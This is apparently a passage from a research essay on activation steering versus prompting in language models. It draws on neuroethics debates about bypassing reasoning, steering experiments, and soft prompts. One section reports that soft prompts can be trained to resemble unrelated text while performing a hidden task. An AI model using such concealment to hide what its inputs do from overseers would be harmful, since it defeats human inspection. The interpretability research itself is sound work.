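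In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common ways of editing activations, including adding a mean difference, move them away from their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless divergence from what they call pernicious divergence. In the simplest harmless case, the change has no effect on the next layer. If a layer reads only the first entry of an activation, (3, 1) and (3, 1000) affect it in the same way, although the second may be far from any activation the model naturally produces. Distance from the natural distribution therefore doesn't by itself show that a computation is abnormal.

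Pernicious divergence can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in all the relevant natural states. Grant and colleagues give an example with four-entry activations (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) and three units, each of which outputs zero if its formula gives a negative number:

- Unit 1: 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: *x*₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄

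The network answers "A" if the outputs sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Two natural states produce each answer. The difference between the mean of the A states and the mean of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to either B state changes the answer to A.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
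| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered from (0, 0, 1, 0): (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered from (0, 0, 1, 1): (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Neither steered state is natural, but they produce the answer A through different units. The state steered from (0, 0, 1, 0) produces it only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. The state steered from (0, 0, 1, 1) produces it through unit 1, which also produces A in a natural state. The same vector can therefore act through a hidden pathway on one input and through an ordinary unit on another.

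A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only later. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can produce a third answer, "C". The signal must be at least 1 without steering, but only above 0.75 when unit 3 is active. A researcher who tested the steered network only with signals of 0.75 or less would see the answer "A" each time and miss the change.

"Pernicious" here means misleading to a researcher who wants to know how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested, and they have no general way to identify harmful cases. Still, hidden pathways are relevant to reasons, because if steering works through a part of a model that text never activates, no evidence or argument in a prompt could have influenced the model by that route.

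Some steering vectors are probably unusual enough that they might create states no prompt can produce. Shih and colleagues' vectors, for example, worked well only when they were many times larger than the change a suitable prompt causes. But we can't tell from a vector's size which parts of the model it activated.

### Steering that stays close to natural states

Steering doesn't always need such large changes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. They made a difference-of-means vector from its 25 most confident and 25 least confident answers. The model's stated confidence rose when they added this vector at the line break just after an answer and fell when they subtracted it there.

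The steered activations' cosine similarity to the unsteered ones stayed above 0.99, and their lengths were between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as well within natural variation. That is fair for the weaker of the two steering strengths, where the similarity was 0.999. At the stronger one it was 0.992 to 0.994, whereas about 95% of pairs of natural activations at that position had a similarity of at least 0.998. So stronger steering kept the activation's length natural but turned it further than a change of question usually does. Similar shifts at the next token had no effect on confidence, which suggests that steering didn't change confidence merely by disturbing the model.

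These measures can't rule out a hidden pathway, since a small change in an unusual direction could activate one. Another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They replaced the activation after one answer with an activation recorded after the answer to a different question. The model's stated confidence in the first answer rose if it had been confident in the other answer and fell if it had been unsure. The inserted activation was prompt-reachable, because a prompt had produced it. Yet the model's confidence in the first answer now depended partly on its confidence in the other, which is no reason to trust the first.

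Researchers can also design steering to follow natural states. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and found that the seven averages formed a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Ordinary steering moves from one day to another in a straight line across the inside of the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint between two opposite points would be the centre, where there are no natural activations.

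They fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared steering along it with steering in a straight line. Steering along the curve moved the model's preferred answer through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made an unrelated token more likely than any day near the middle of the path. Across tasks with days, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve produced answer probabilities that were on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones than straight-line steering did. This fits Sarfati and colleagues' finding that steering in a straight line distorted a model's estimate of a bell curve.

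Leaving the manifold can therefore make a model behave abnormally, but this is partly because the steering follows a straight line, and a better path can reduce the problem. A better path still doesn't give the model a reason for its answer. If someone asks which day comes four days after Monday and steers the model along the curve from Friday to Sunday, it may answer "Sunday" with quite natural probabilities, even though nothing in the question supports that answer.

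### What an unnatural state is evidence of

Mishra and colleagues' own conclusion, that successful steering doesn't show a prompt could have the same effect, withstands these objections. Researchers therefore have to test prompts separately. But the theorems don't rule out a prompt with the same effect, since different activations can lead to the same answer.

If an influence's effect depends on the unnaturalness of the state it creates, that can also be evidence that it bypassed the model's reasons. Grant and colleagues suggest checking for this dependence by moving the steered activation to the nearest point in the natural range and seeing whether the effect disappears. In their example, both steered B states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where every unit outputs zero and the answer goes back to B. In a real model, such a result would suggest that the vector had worked by creating a combination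 of activations that text doesn't produce. It wouldn't prove this, because researchers can sample only some of a model's natural states.

An unnatural state doesn't always disrupt reasoning, though. Shih and colleagues edited the activation at a written state, creating a combination that no prompt would produce, but their models usually still applied the next move correctly. Nor does a natural activation guarantee that the model has been given a reason, since Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's confidence with an activation taken from another prompt. To tell whether the model has been given a reason, we have to look at what the activation represents and how the model uses it.

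## The view that the line depends on how reasoning is involved, not on the channel

Philosophers were comparing arguments with drugs and electrodes long before anyone steered a language model. In *Changing our minds*, Levy (2010) begins by distinguishing two basic ways to change someone's mind. The traditional way is to present evidence and argument, which raises its own moral problems, such as whether we may hide evidence we know is misleading. The other way is to act on the brain. Most people find this more worrying, and philosophers disagree about whether the worry comes from the route into the mind or from something that usually accompanies that route.

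### Levy's parity principle

Levy argues that the morality of intervening in an agent's mind depends on how the intervention affects the agent, and that the means used make no moral difference in themselves. If a drug and a course of therapy have the same effects on a patient, including side effects, using the drug is morally no worse than using the therapy. Levy calls this the parity principle.

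One argument for this view relies on the extended mind thesis, the claim that mental states can extend beyond the skull. In the standard example, Otto has a poor memory and uses a notebook to look up what other people would remember. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, someone who alters it has intervened in his mind without touching his brain. Levy concludes in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that interventions in the brain aren't especially problematic just because they are internal.

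Danaher, in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes a strong version of the ethical parity principle, which requires the extended mind thesis to be true, from a weak version, which requires only that minds depend heavily on their surroundings. The weak version holds that an objection to changing someone's brain counts equally against changing her surroundings when it applies to both. DeMarco and Ford, in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014), reject the strong version and substantially modify the weak one.

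Danaher agrees with critics that brains and notebooks differ in important ways. For instance, remembering something changes the memory, and a damaged brain is harder to replace than a lost notebook. But he thinks external aids may bypass reasoning more than internal ones do. A phone app that recommends good deeds and rewards people for doing them may leave them knowing what to do but not why. By contrast, a drug that increased legislators' empathy might help them see moral issues they had missed, though it could also distort their judgement. This comparison rests on predictions about technology. The app is the more useful example because it shows that a message can arrive through the senses and still give people nothing to reason about.

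The parity principle allows a moral difference between an argument and an electrode only if they differ in what they do to the agent. Much then depends on what counts as an effect. Suppose the honest cousin's report and the other cousin's drug leave the woman equally confident in her brother. If only her confidence counts, the two influences are morally equal. If her grounds for that confidence also count, Levy can object to the drug because it gives her none, without mentioning the channel.

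### Control over what enters the mind

Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, the principle's best-known critics, argue that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities and so produce states that people control less and that reflect less of who they are.

It is hard to say what makes an intervention direct. *Moral Enhancement* (Focquaert and Schermer, 2015) reproduces a comment by Bublitz and replies to it. Bublitz imagines two people who see the same psychedelic patterns, one by watching a screen and the other by taking a pill. Light from the screen affects the brain almost at once, while the pill has to pass through the gut and bloodstream first. If a shorter causal chain makes an influence more direct, the screen is more direct than the pill, which is the opposite of what people usually mean.

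Bublitz therefore defines indirect interventions as stimuli that people perceive through their outward senses, and direct interventions as those that take any other route. He thinks the route matters because people have more control over what they see and hear than over chemicals or electric currents, and most control over stimuli they are aware of. In *Why Means Matter*, he concludes that the law should prohibit direct interventions made without consent, with few exceptions, and generally permit indirect ones, especially those that count as free speech.

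Levy replies that influences we process psychologically can destroy control as thoroughly as brain interventions can, and that they currently threaten people's autonomy far more often. He concludes that the distinction isn't a useful rule of thumb. It may still be useful to lawmakers, who have to classify interventions in advance, but as an account of bypassing it has exceptions in both directions.

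A subliminal message enters through the eyes but gives the viewer nothing to consider. If the woman has a cochlear implant, the honest cousin's report reaches her through electrodes that stimulate her auditory nerve, and she can still weigh it as well as anyone else could. Researchers have also linked three people's brains so that they could play a simple computer game together. Two players told the third whether to rotate a falling block by stimulating the visual part of the third player's brain, which produced a flash of light. Some of the signals were deliberately false, so the third player had to judge whether to trust them, even though they didn't come through the eyes.

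### Active and passive influences

Focquaert and Schermer replace the distinction between direct and indirect interventions with one between active and passive interventions. An active intervention works only if the person makes an effort, while a passive one works by itself. The difference is a matter of degree. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients practise new ways of thinking, is highly active. Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a current, is highly passive, and drugs fall between the two.

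They worry that passive changes are more likely to be abrupt or concealed, and so harder to reflect on. Doctors described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric after deep brain stimulation. He took out several mortgages to buy houses and denied that his personality had changed. He admitted his impaired judgement only when the stimulation was off, but then his physical symptoms returned.

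Bublitz doubts that effort is the right criterion. A film about refugees can change people's views on immigration while they watch passively, whereas someone who has taken LSD may think hard about how the drug is altering her perceptions. People can also reflect on a drug's effects after it wears off, even if they did nothing to bring those effects about. Bublitz suggests control as the criterion instead. A patient who adjusts her own brain stimulator is passive in Focquaert and Schermer's sense, but she is still in control. The problem arises when someone else controls the device without her consent. Focquaert and Schermer accept most of this and say they will consider treating active participation as one aspect of control.

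Schermer and Focquaert (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, also answer the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw. Shaw separates three issues in their account: whether a change is sudden, whether the person can reject it at any time, and whether the person rationally endorses it.

Shaw's test is whether an influence changes people by giving them good reasons to change. Shaw argues that suddenness is a poor guide, because a weekly injection could increase someone's empathy little by little, while a reckless driver might reform immediately after hearing a crash victim speak. Shaw also argues that autonomy doesn't require the power to reject a change at will. Someone might follow a moral argument to an inconvenient conclusion, wish she could stop believing it, and find that she can't. She is still autonomous, because she could have rejected the argument if she had found it unpersuasive.

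Schermer and Focquaert largely agree. They say that passive interventions are more likely to be sudden but aren't always, and they class subliminal messages as completely passive and hypnosis as mostly passive. On rejection, they reply that people have a right to refuse an intervention whatever their reasons, even if it would make them better at governing their own lives. They add that reasoning alone may not make someone more empathetic or self-controlled. A man may decide for good reasons to become more patient, and then achieve it through practice or perhaps by taking a pill, although the pill itself doesn't give him any reasons.

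Shaw's test comes closest to the idea of engaging reasons, but it shouldn't require the reasons to be good. Deception fails her test because of that requirement. But an influence can engage a person's reasoning through a false consideration as well as a true one. Suppose a third cousin lies to the woman about the two repaid loans. The lie wrongs her, though not in the way drugging her would. It works only because she reasons from it, and it would have failed if she had already seen her brother's bank statements.

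### Responding to reasons and feeling alienated

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons. In their theory of moral responsibility, the mechanism must be receptive, meaning it recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern, and reactive, meaning it can turn those reasons into choices. We test this by keeping the mechanism the same and imagining different reasons. If a woman with an addiction would stop buying her drug when its price rose, her behaviour shows some reactivity. In the loan case, the process that followed the honest cousin's report would pass this test, and the one that followed the drug probably wouldn't.

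This test can miss some kinds of manipulation if we apply it only at the moment of action. For example, a surgeon might implant a desire and leave the patient able to reason well about how to satisfy it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require the mechanism to be the agent's own, which depends partly on the mechanism's history.

The same problem arises in debates about free will. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, discusses an argument that starts with someone who is manipulated into an action, for example by brain surgery, and doesn't seem responsible for it. If ordinary people in a deterministic world don't differ from her in any way that matters, they aren't responsible for their actions either. One reply, the bypassing view, is that manipulation differs from ordinary causes because it bypasses the agent's own capacities. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual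 neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, applies such views to brain interventions that a state might impose on offenders to stop them reoffending.

Other philosophers and lawyers approach the issue through a right to mental integrity, but they disagree about what it would protect. One narrow proposal covers only interventions that bypass reasoning and reliably alienate people from their own mental states, so that their thoughts or feelings seem foreign to them. Consent doesn't prevent this kind of harm, since a patient with Parkinson's disease may accept feelings that seem foreign to her in exchange for relief from her tremor. The right can't guarantee full control over our thoughts, because nobody chooses each thought before having it, or protect us from every harmful influence, because a parent's unkind remark would then violate it.

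Alienation is a real harm, but it is a poor test of whether a change bypassed someone's reasoning. The woman who drank the tea doesn't find her trust in her brother strange, and the man who bought the houses saw nothing wrong with himself. If bypassing required alienation, a manipulator could avoid the charge by making the change feel natural.

### Four ways to make a woman trust her brother

We can compare these accounts by imagining four ways in which the woman might come to believe that her brother is reliable:

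- **An argument:** the honest cousin tells her about the two repaid loans.
- **A subliminal cue:** a screen flashes the words "trust him" too briefly for her to notice.
- **A stimulant:** she takes a pill that helps her concentrate, then reads her brother's bank statements and finds the repayments.
- **An electrode:** a surgeon implants a device that makes her believe he is reliable.

| Influence | Does it enter through the senses? | Does it require her effort? | Does her reasoning produce the belief? | Does the belief respond to later evidence? |
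|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Subliminal cue | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Stimulant | The pill doesn't, but the statements do | The pill doesn't, but reading does | Yes | Usually |
| Electrode | No | No | No | Depends on the device |

Bublitz's definition groups the subliminal cue with the argument and the pill with the electrode, although he adds that people have less control over stimuli they don't notice. Focquaert and Schermer's distinction groups the cue, the pill and the electrode together, because none of them requires effort to work. Under the parity principle, we can't classify any of the four until we know what it did to the woman. On the mental integrity account, the electrode is objectionable only if the belief is likely to feel foreign to her.

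If we ask instead whether her reasoning produced the belief, the stimulant belongs in the same category as the argument. This seems right, because the pill helped her concentrate on the bank statements that persuaded her. If the statements had shown two defaults, the same pill would have helped her decide against the loan.

The answers in the last two columns of the table can differ. One electrode might produce a belief that she abandons as soon as she sees evidence of a default. Another might hold the belief in place for as long as the current is on. Her reasoning produced neither belief. The reverse also happens, as when someone joins a political movement because of its arguments and afterwards dismisses every objection to it.

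Contributors to the debate often treat these two issues as one. Focquaert and Schermer, for example, treat the ability to reflect on a change as central to an active intervention, but Bublitz points out that people can reflect afterwards on changes they did nothing to produce. How an influence produced a change determines whether it bypassed someone's reasons. The harm the bypassing does, and how easily the person can recover from it, depend partly on whether the resulting belief responds to evidence.

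### Why a shared medium doesn't settle the question

According to the identity argument, prompts and steering vectors both work by shifting activations, so either both bypass a model's reasons or neither does. Bublitz starts from a similar fact about people. Every intervention, including talking therapy, first causes a physical process in the brain, and nobody can change a mental state without changing the corresponding brain state. Focquaert and Schermer agree, and add that therapy and medication for anxiety may even produce the same brain changes. They all conclude that asking whether an intervention targets the mind or the brain is meaningless. But they still consider therapy and medication different kinds of influence, because the two differ in the process that leads to the change.

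The identity argument uses "the same means" in two senses and doesn't establish its conclusion in either. If the phrase means only that prompts and steering both shift activations, we can't conclude anything about reasons, since the honest cousin and the drug both change the woman's neurons. If it means that they work by the same process, the inference is more plausible, but the fact that both shift activations isn't enough to show that they share a process.

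Its defenders can reply that prompts and steering vectors may work by the same process, and that the human cases don't show otherwise. We have good evidence that people follow arguments, because we do it ourselves and because listeners can often say what is wrong with a bad one. For a language model, someone has to show that being given a reason differs from being pushed towards an answer.

Fluent text isn't enough to show that reasoning produced a model's answer. The woman who drank the tea could also explain her loan sensibly. A model might write a convincing case for lending even though something irrelevant, such as the order of the examples in its prompt, decided the answer. Li and colleagues found that starting a new line changed how much the same coin tosses affected a model's prediction. If most prompts work this way, prompting a model is more like showing it a subliminal cue than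 giving it an argument.

This reply is right that the difference needs evidence, but the claim that steering bypasses reasons needs evidence too. A steering vector enters partway through a model's processing, much as a cochlear implant's signal enters partway along the path from the ear to the brain. We can't tell from the point of entry alone whether the later processing weighs reasons.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, apply the worry about bypassing to Emma, an imagined computer emulation of a human brain. When Emma begins to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company that made her deletes the belief. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing, because many such edits would "short-circuit her normal belief-forming processes". That description is reasonable for Emma, who is stipulated to have a human-like mind. With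 a language model, researchers have to find out how it normally reaches an answer before they can say that a vector bypassed that process.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that reasons don't guide a language model's outputs at all. A model may write out several explanations and select the most common one, but he thinks it doesn't understand them as competing reasons or endorse any of them. If he is right, the distinction between engaging and bypassing a model's reasons doesn't apply to prompts or steering vectors. Goldstein and Levinstein give some reason to doubt this view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, citing a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, from whose activations researchers could predict the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. They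 leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent to treat its actions as its own commitments. A model that doesn't do this could still process a relevant consideration differently from an irrelevant one, and experiments can measure that difference.

### Three tests for a language model

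The human debate suggests three tests:

1. Does the influence carry a particular reason?
2. Does its result yield to evidence?
3. Can the agent notice the influence and reject it?

Researchers can test whether a particular reason caused the change in a model's recommendation by altering that reason. For example, they could edit the prompt about the borrower who repaid his last two loans so that his mother repaid them for him. The tone would be just as favourable, but the reason to trust him would be weaker, so the recommendation should weaken too. The model should also be able to use the original fact for other purposes, such as deciding how large a loan would be safe. A prompt that merely repeats "he is reliable" would probably fail this test, even though it is text.

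Influences that create desires are harder to classify. A drug that makes people thirsty gives them a reason to drink, and they can still decide whether to do so, but the thirst didn't come from their reasoning. Similarly, a steering vector might give a model a preference without engaging its reasons, and the model then weighs that preference as usual when it chooses an answer. Whether steering engages the model's reasons therefore depends on whether we ask about the preference or the choice.

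The test of evidence applies to the final belief, and steered beliefs about coin tosses have had mixed results on it. The test doesn't require that the agent be able to give up the belief just because she wants to, as Shaw's inconvenient moral argument shows. Passing or failing the test doesn't settle whether reasoning produced the belief, as the electrode and the political movement illustrate.

Noticing an influence and rejecting it are both aspects of control, and an agent can do one without the other. Someone may realise that she has been drugged but be unable to shake off the effect. Someone else may discard a suspicion that a subliminal cue gave her because the facts don't support it, without learning about the cue. Noticing isn't always necessary for reasoning, because people often take in a sound consideration and forget where they heard it. But an agent that can't detect an influence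 can't correct for it, and the case of the man with the brain stimulator shows how harmful that can be.

For a language model, researchers should check that any rejection is a response to the influence itself. A model that refuses every unusual request might appear to resist a steering vector without having detected it. Researchers also need to compare steering with prompts that are hard to detect, such as a slight bias in the choice of examples. Otherwise, a difference between the effects of an open argument and a hidden vector might be due to concealment rather than the channel.

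The honest cousin's argument would normally pass all three tests. The subliminal cue carries no particular reason, and the woman can't notice it, but her trust might still disappear as soon as she saw evidence of a default.

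## Whether text carries particular reasons that steering vectors lack

A Kantian and a utilitarian may both advise someone not to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because it would do more harm than good. Since only their reasons differ, cases like this can show whether an influence on a language model carries a particular reason or just pushes towards a type of answer. Xu and Sun (2026) used such cases to compare prompts and steering vectors in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*.

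### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

Xu and Sun gave moral dilemmas from two public collections to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a neutral prompt, they asked for a decision and a short explanation. In other prompts, they asked for both under either Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, or act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces.

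They built the Kantian vector from the difference between the activations at the last token of the Kantian and neutral prompts, and built the utilitarian vector in the same way. They then applied each vector persistently, at one layer, to eight dilemmas not used to build it. A separate model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks. It gave credit for applying a framework's standard to the case, but none for merely naming the framework.

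Researchers usually compare a steering vector with no steering or with a random vector, which doesn't show whether the effect is specific to the vector's content. Suppose an answer's Kantian score is 0.5 with no steering or a random vector, 0.7 with the Kantian vector, and 0.68 with the utilitarian vector. Then only 0.02 of the Kantian vector's gain is specific to Kantianism. Xu and Sun call this 0.02 difference the Kantian vector's specificity, and they average specificity over the two frameworks. They consider an average below 1/12, or about 0.08, too small to be useful.

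The prompts separated the frameworks almost completely. On average, each framework's score was 0.74 to 0.98 higher when the prompt asked for that framework than when it asked for the other. The vectors hardly separated them. Xu and Sun tried three ways of building the vectors and two strengths in each model, and all 18 combinations fell below the margin. They repeated one combination on 24 more dilemmas and got the same result. In earlier trials, three combinations had passed a standard check of usefulness, but their specificity was close to zero.

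The two answers in a pair were identical word for word in 19% to 59% of pairs at the lower strength, depending on the model, and in 5% to 31% at the higher strength. In Qwen, most of the identical answers were the same as the unsteered answer. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of them differed from it, so the Kantian and utilitarian vectors had changed the answer in exactly the same way.

In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. With a prompt for a Kantian answer, OLMo's response was that nobody could will that falsifying evidence become a universal law. This response scored 1 for Kantianism and 0 for utilitarianism. With either steering vector, OLMo's response was nearly the same as its usual one about fairness and due process, which scored 0.83 for both theories.

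### The shared request and the specific remainder

The vectors behave alike because they mostly point the same way. Any two vectors can be written as

*v*(Kantian) = *s* + *d*

*v*(utilitarian) = *s* − *d*

where *s* is their average and *d* is half their difference. If the Kantian vector is (4, 1) and the utilitarian vector is (4, −1), then *s* is (4, 0) and *d* is (0, 1). The squared length of the Kantian vector is 16 + 1 = 17, of which *d* contributes 1, or about 6%. In the three models, the specific part *d* accounted for 5% to 8% of the squared length.

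The neutral prompt contains no request for a framework, so subtracting it leaves the effect of that request in both vectors. Xu and Sun checked this by comparing *s* with the effects of other prompts. *s* pointed in much the same direction as the effect of requesting an unnamed ethical framework, and less in the direction of the effect of a filler paragraph as long as the frameworks' definitions. The effects of prompts for three other ethical theories also shared a large component with *s*. So did the effects of requests for an economic or legal perspective, which suggests that *s* isn't specific to ethics.

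The vectors in the main experiment were fairly weak, at a sixth to a half of the natural length, which is the length of the average difference between the prompted and neutral activations. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether stronger vectors would work better. At one and two times the natural length, only pairs in OLMo reached the margin, and in those pairs both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, with the Kantian one lowering it more. Changing the layer helped in only one of 24 tests.

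Steering along *d* alone worked better. At its natural length, *d* recovered about a tenth of the separation that prompts achieved, no more than a random vector did. Scaled up, it recovered a quarter to four tenths before the answers became too incoherent or inaccurate, compared with at most an eighth for a random vector. A vector can therefore carry some information about which framework to apply, though the vector produced by the usual method is dominated by the general request.

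The same method also worked for tone. Vectors for optimism and pessimism had much less in common, and at twice their natural length each moved answers towards its own tone. Their specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin, which shows that the test can detect a difference when one exists. The result also fits the idea that steering vectors convey a general leaning better than a particular line of thought.

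### Why copying one token's state isn't enough

Xu and Sun also took the model's state at the final token of a Kantian or utilitarian prompt and copied it, at every layer, into a run on the neutral prompt. The model then gave the same probabilities for the first token of its answer as with the full instruction, but the answers that followed recovered at most a tenth of the prompts' effect.

Earlier results seem to conflict with this, but they came from tasks that needed only a short answer, such as the past tense of a verb. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors came from a single position and largely replaced a prompt's examples. Shih and colleagues copied the final token's activations at one layer and all later ones, and each of two models then preferred the right answer in all 64 of its tests. Copying them at one layer alone had less than 2% of that effect. In the cheating dilemma, OLMo's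 Kantian answer and its ordinary one both begin with the word "Decision", so getting the first word right achieves very little. The difference appears later, in the explanation, where new tokens could attend to the instruction again if it were still in the prompt, but after the copying it isn't there. Xu and Sun conclude that an instruction acts from its own positions in the text and that no single later position sums it up.

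The study covers only small models, and its edits either add fixed vectors or copy the state of one token. Richer edits, such as Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific ones, can imitate prompts more closely. A second judge model from another family classified the main results in the same way, but the two models' Kantian scores agreed only weakly. The scores also measure the reasoning in the written answer, which may not be the reasoning that produced the decision.

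### What a question does that an added vector can't

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied how changing the question changes a model's activations. For example, they gave a model nearly 2,000 short stories, asking first what each was about and then what emotion it expressed. They looked for a single rule that would convert the first set of activations into the second, first trying to add a fixed vector and then trying more flexible rules.

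Adding one vector explained more of the change than any other step. But it moves every story by the same amount and so can't alter the distances between them. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents topic and the second represents emotion:

- Happy story about work: (0, 0)
- Happy story about travel: (4, 0)
- Sad story about work: (0, 1)

The two happy stories are 4 apart, while the two stories about work are only 1 apart, so the model groups the stories by topic. Adding the same vector to all three doesn't change these distances. To group the stories by emotion, we have to rescale each entry, for instance by dividing the first by 4 and multiplying the second by 4. The happy stories are then 1 apart and the stories about work are 4 apart.

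Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested six language and vision-language models. Rescaling the activation helped, but only an affine map came close to the new grouping. An affine map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a vector, so it can also mix entries with one another. The models' answers improved with each more flexible rule. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested only short instructions, at the last token of the prompt and one layer at a time.

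In both studies, most of the measured change is common to many cases, and a much smaller part determines which answer is appropriate. A fixed vector captures the common part well. This may be why steering often makes a model cheerful or formal but does badly when the right response depends on the details of the case. But an affine map is also an internal edit, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied theirs by replacing activations. Their result suggests a weakness in adding one vector at one layer and doesn't show that only text can reorganise what a model attends to.

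### Text that gives no reason

Xu and Sun's prompts specified which framework to use, whereas their vectors mostly conveyed that the model should use one. But "answer as a Kantian" is still only a request. It gives the model grounds for thinking that the user wants a Kantian answer, but not that Kantianism is true. Adding a definition explains what Kantians believe without defending it, so the experiment compares two ways of making a request.

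Prompts can contain several kinds of material, which differ in what they give the model to reason from. Suppose a model has to advise the woman on lending money to her brother:

| Kind of text | Example | Does it support the view that he will repay? | What should cancel its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Bank statements showing two repaid loans | Yes | Proof that the statements are forged |
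| Argument | "He repaid two loans on a lower salary, so he can afford this one" | Yes, if the premises are true and support the conclusion | A false premise or a gap in the reasoning |
| Testimony | "His landlord says he always pays on time" | As far as the landlord is honest and well informed | Signs that the landlord is lying or guessing |
| Bare instruction | "Recommend the loan" | No | Withdrawal of the instruction |
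| Filler | A passage about the town library | No | It should have no effect in the first place |

An instruction can still be a reason to act. An assistant that writes a cheerful reply because its user asked for one is responding to what the user wants. But if an instruction to recommend the loan leads the same assistant to believe that the brother is reliable, the instruction has produced that belief without supporting it.

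Text can also work without making an intelligible request. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) mentions an automated search that found effective prompts that people couldn't read, though they were made of ordinary tokens. And a prompt may contain good evidence that the model weighs badly, as the coin-toss experiments showed.

Different kinds of text may work through partly different parts of a model. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues compared prompts that showed examples of a task, such as Japan followed by Tokyo, with prompts that described the task, such as an instruction to map a country to its capital. For each kind of prompt, they identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to performing the tasks. The two lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-weight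 Llama models and four in the 8-billion-weight ones. Adding vectors made from both kinds of prompt usually worked better than adding either vector alone, though for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

Davidson and colleagues found that two prompts for the same task can produce the same answer through largely different components of the model. They didn't compare evidence with instructions, but their result is a reason not to assume that a model processes all text in the same way.

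Xu and Sun's method could test for reasons more directly. Researchers could build one vector from prompts that recommend a loan because the borrower repaid earlier ones, and another from prompts that recommend it because he has had a pay rise. They would then steer the model with each vector in turn and tell it that the pay rise has been cancelled. This news should weaken the recommendation much more with the pay-rise vector if the vectors carry their particular reasons, but about equally with both if they carry only a favourable attitude to the borrower.

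### Soft prompts

A soft prompt enters a model by the same route as text but contains no words. Developers keep the model's weights fixed and use gradient descent to train a short series of vectors, which replace token embeddings at the start of the input. *Discourse-Aware Soft Prompting for Text Generation* (2021) describes prefix tuning, a related method that Li and Liang introduced in 2021, in which developers train keys and values for extra positions at every attention layer.

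Later tokens attend to a prefix's positions just as they attend to words, so the prefix's effect depends on each token's query. In this respect a prefix behaves more like a prompt than like a fixed steering vector. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the pattern of attention considerably and that longer ones changed it more. It disputes an influential earlier analysis, which held that a prefix can only add a bias to an attention layer's output.

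We can try to read a soft prompt by replacing each of its vectors with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, but the result can be badly misleading. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts to do one task while keeping them close to a text of their choice, such as a piece of code or the instructions for a different task, so the nearest words gave a reader no idea what the prompt did. Across five classification tasks and 62 texts, keeping the prompt close to the chosen text usually reduced accuracy by no more than about 2%. On film reviews, for example, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%.

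Some soft prompts are easier to interpret. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors often included the labels the model had to choose between. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing soft prompts with their nearest words gives gibberish and loses all the benefit. But *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that the same replacement kept most of the benefit in a model that handles images and text.

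Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a language model to translate soft prompts into English. The translations kept about 32% of the original performance when used as prompts, and human-written descriptions of the tasks did only slightly better. The translations described each task but not how to do it, partly because the training data contained only task descriptions. The soft prompts may therefore hold more than the translator could express.

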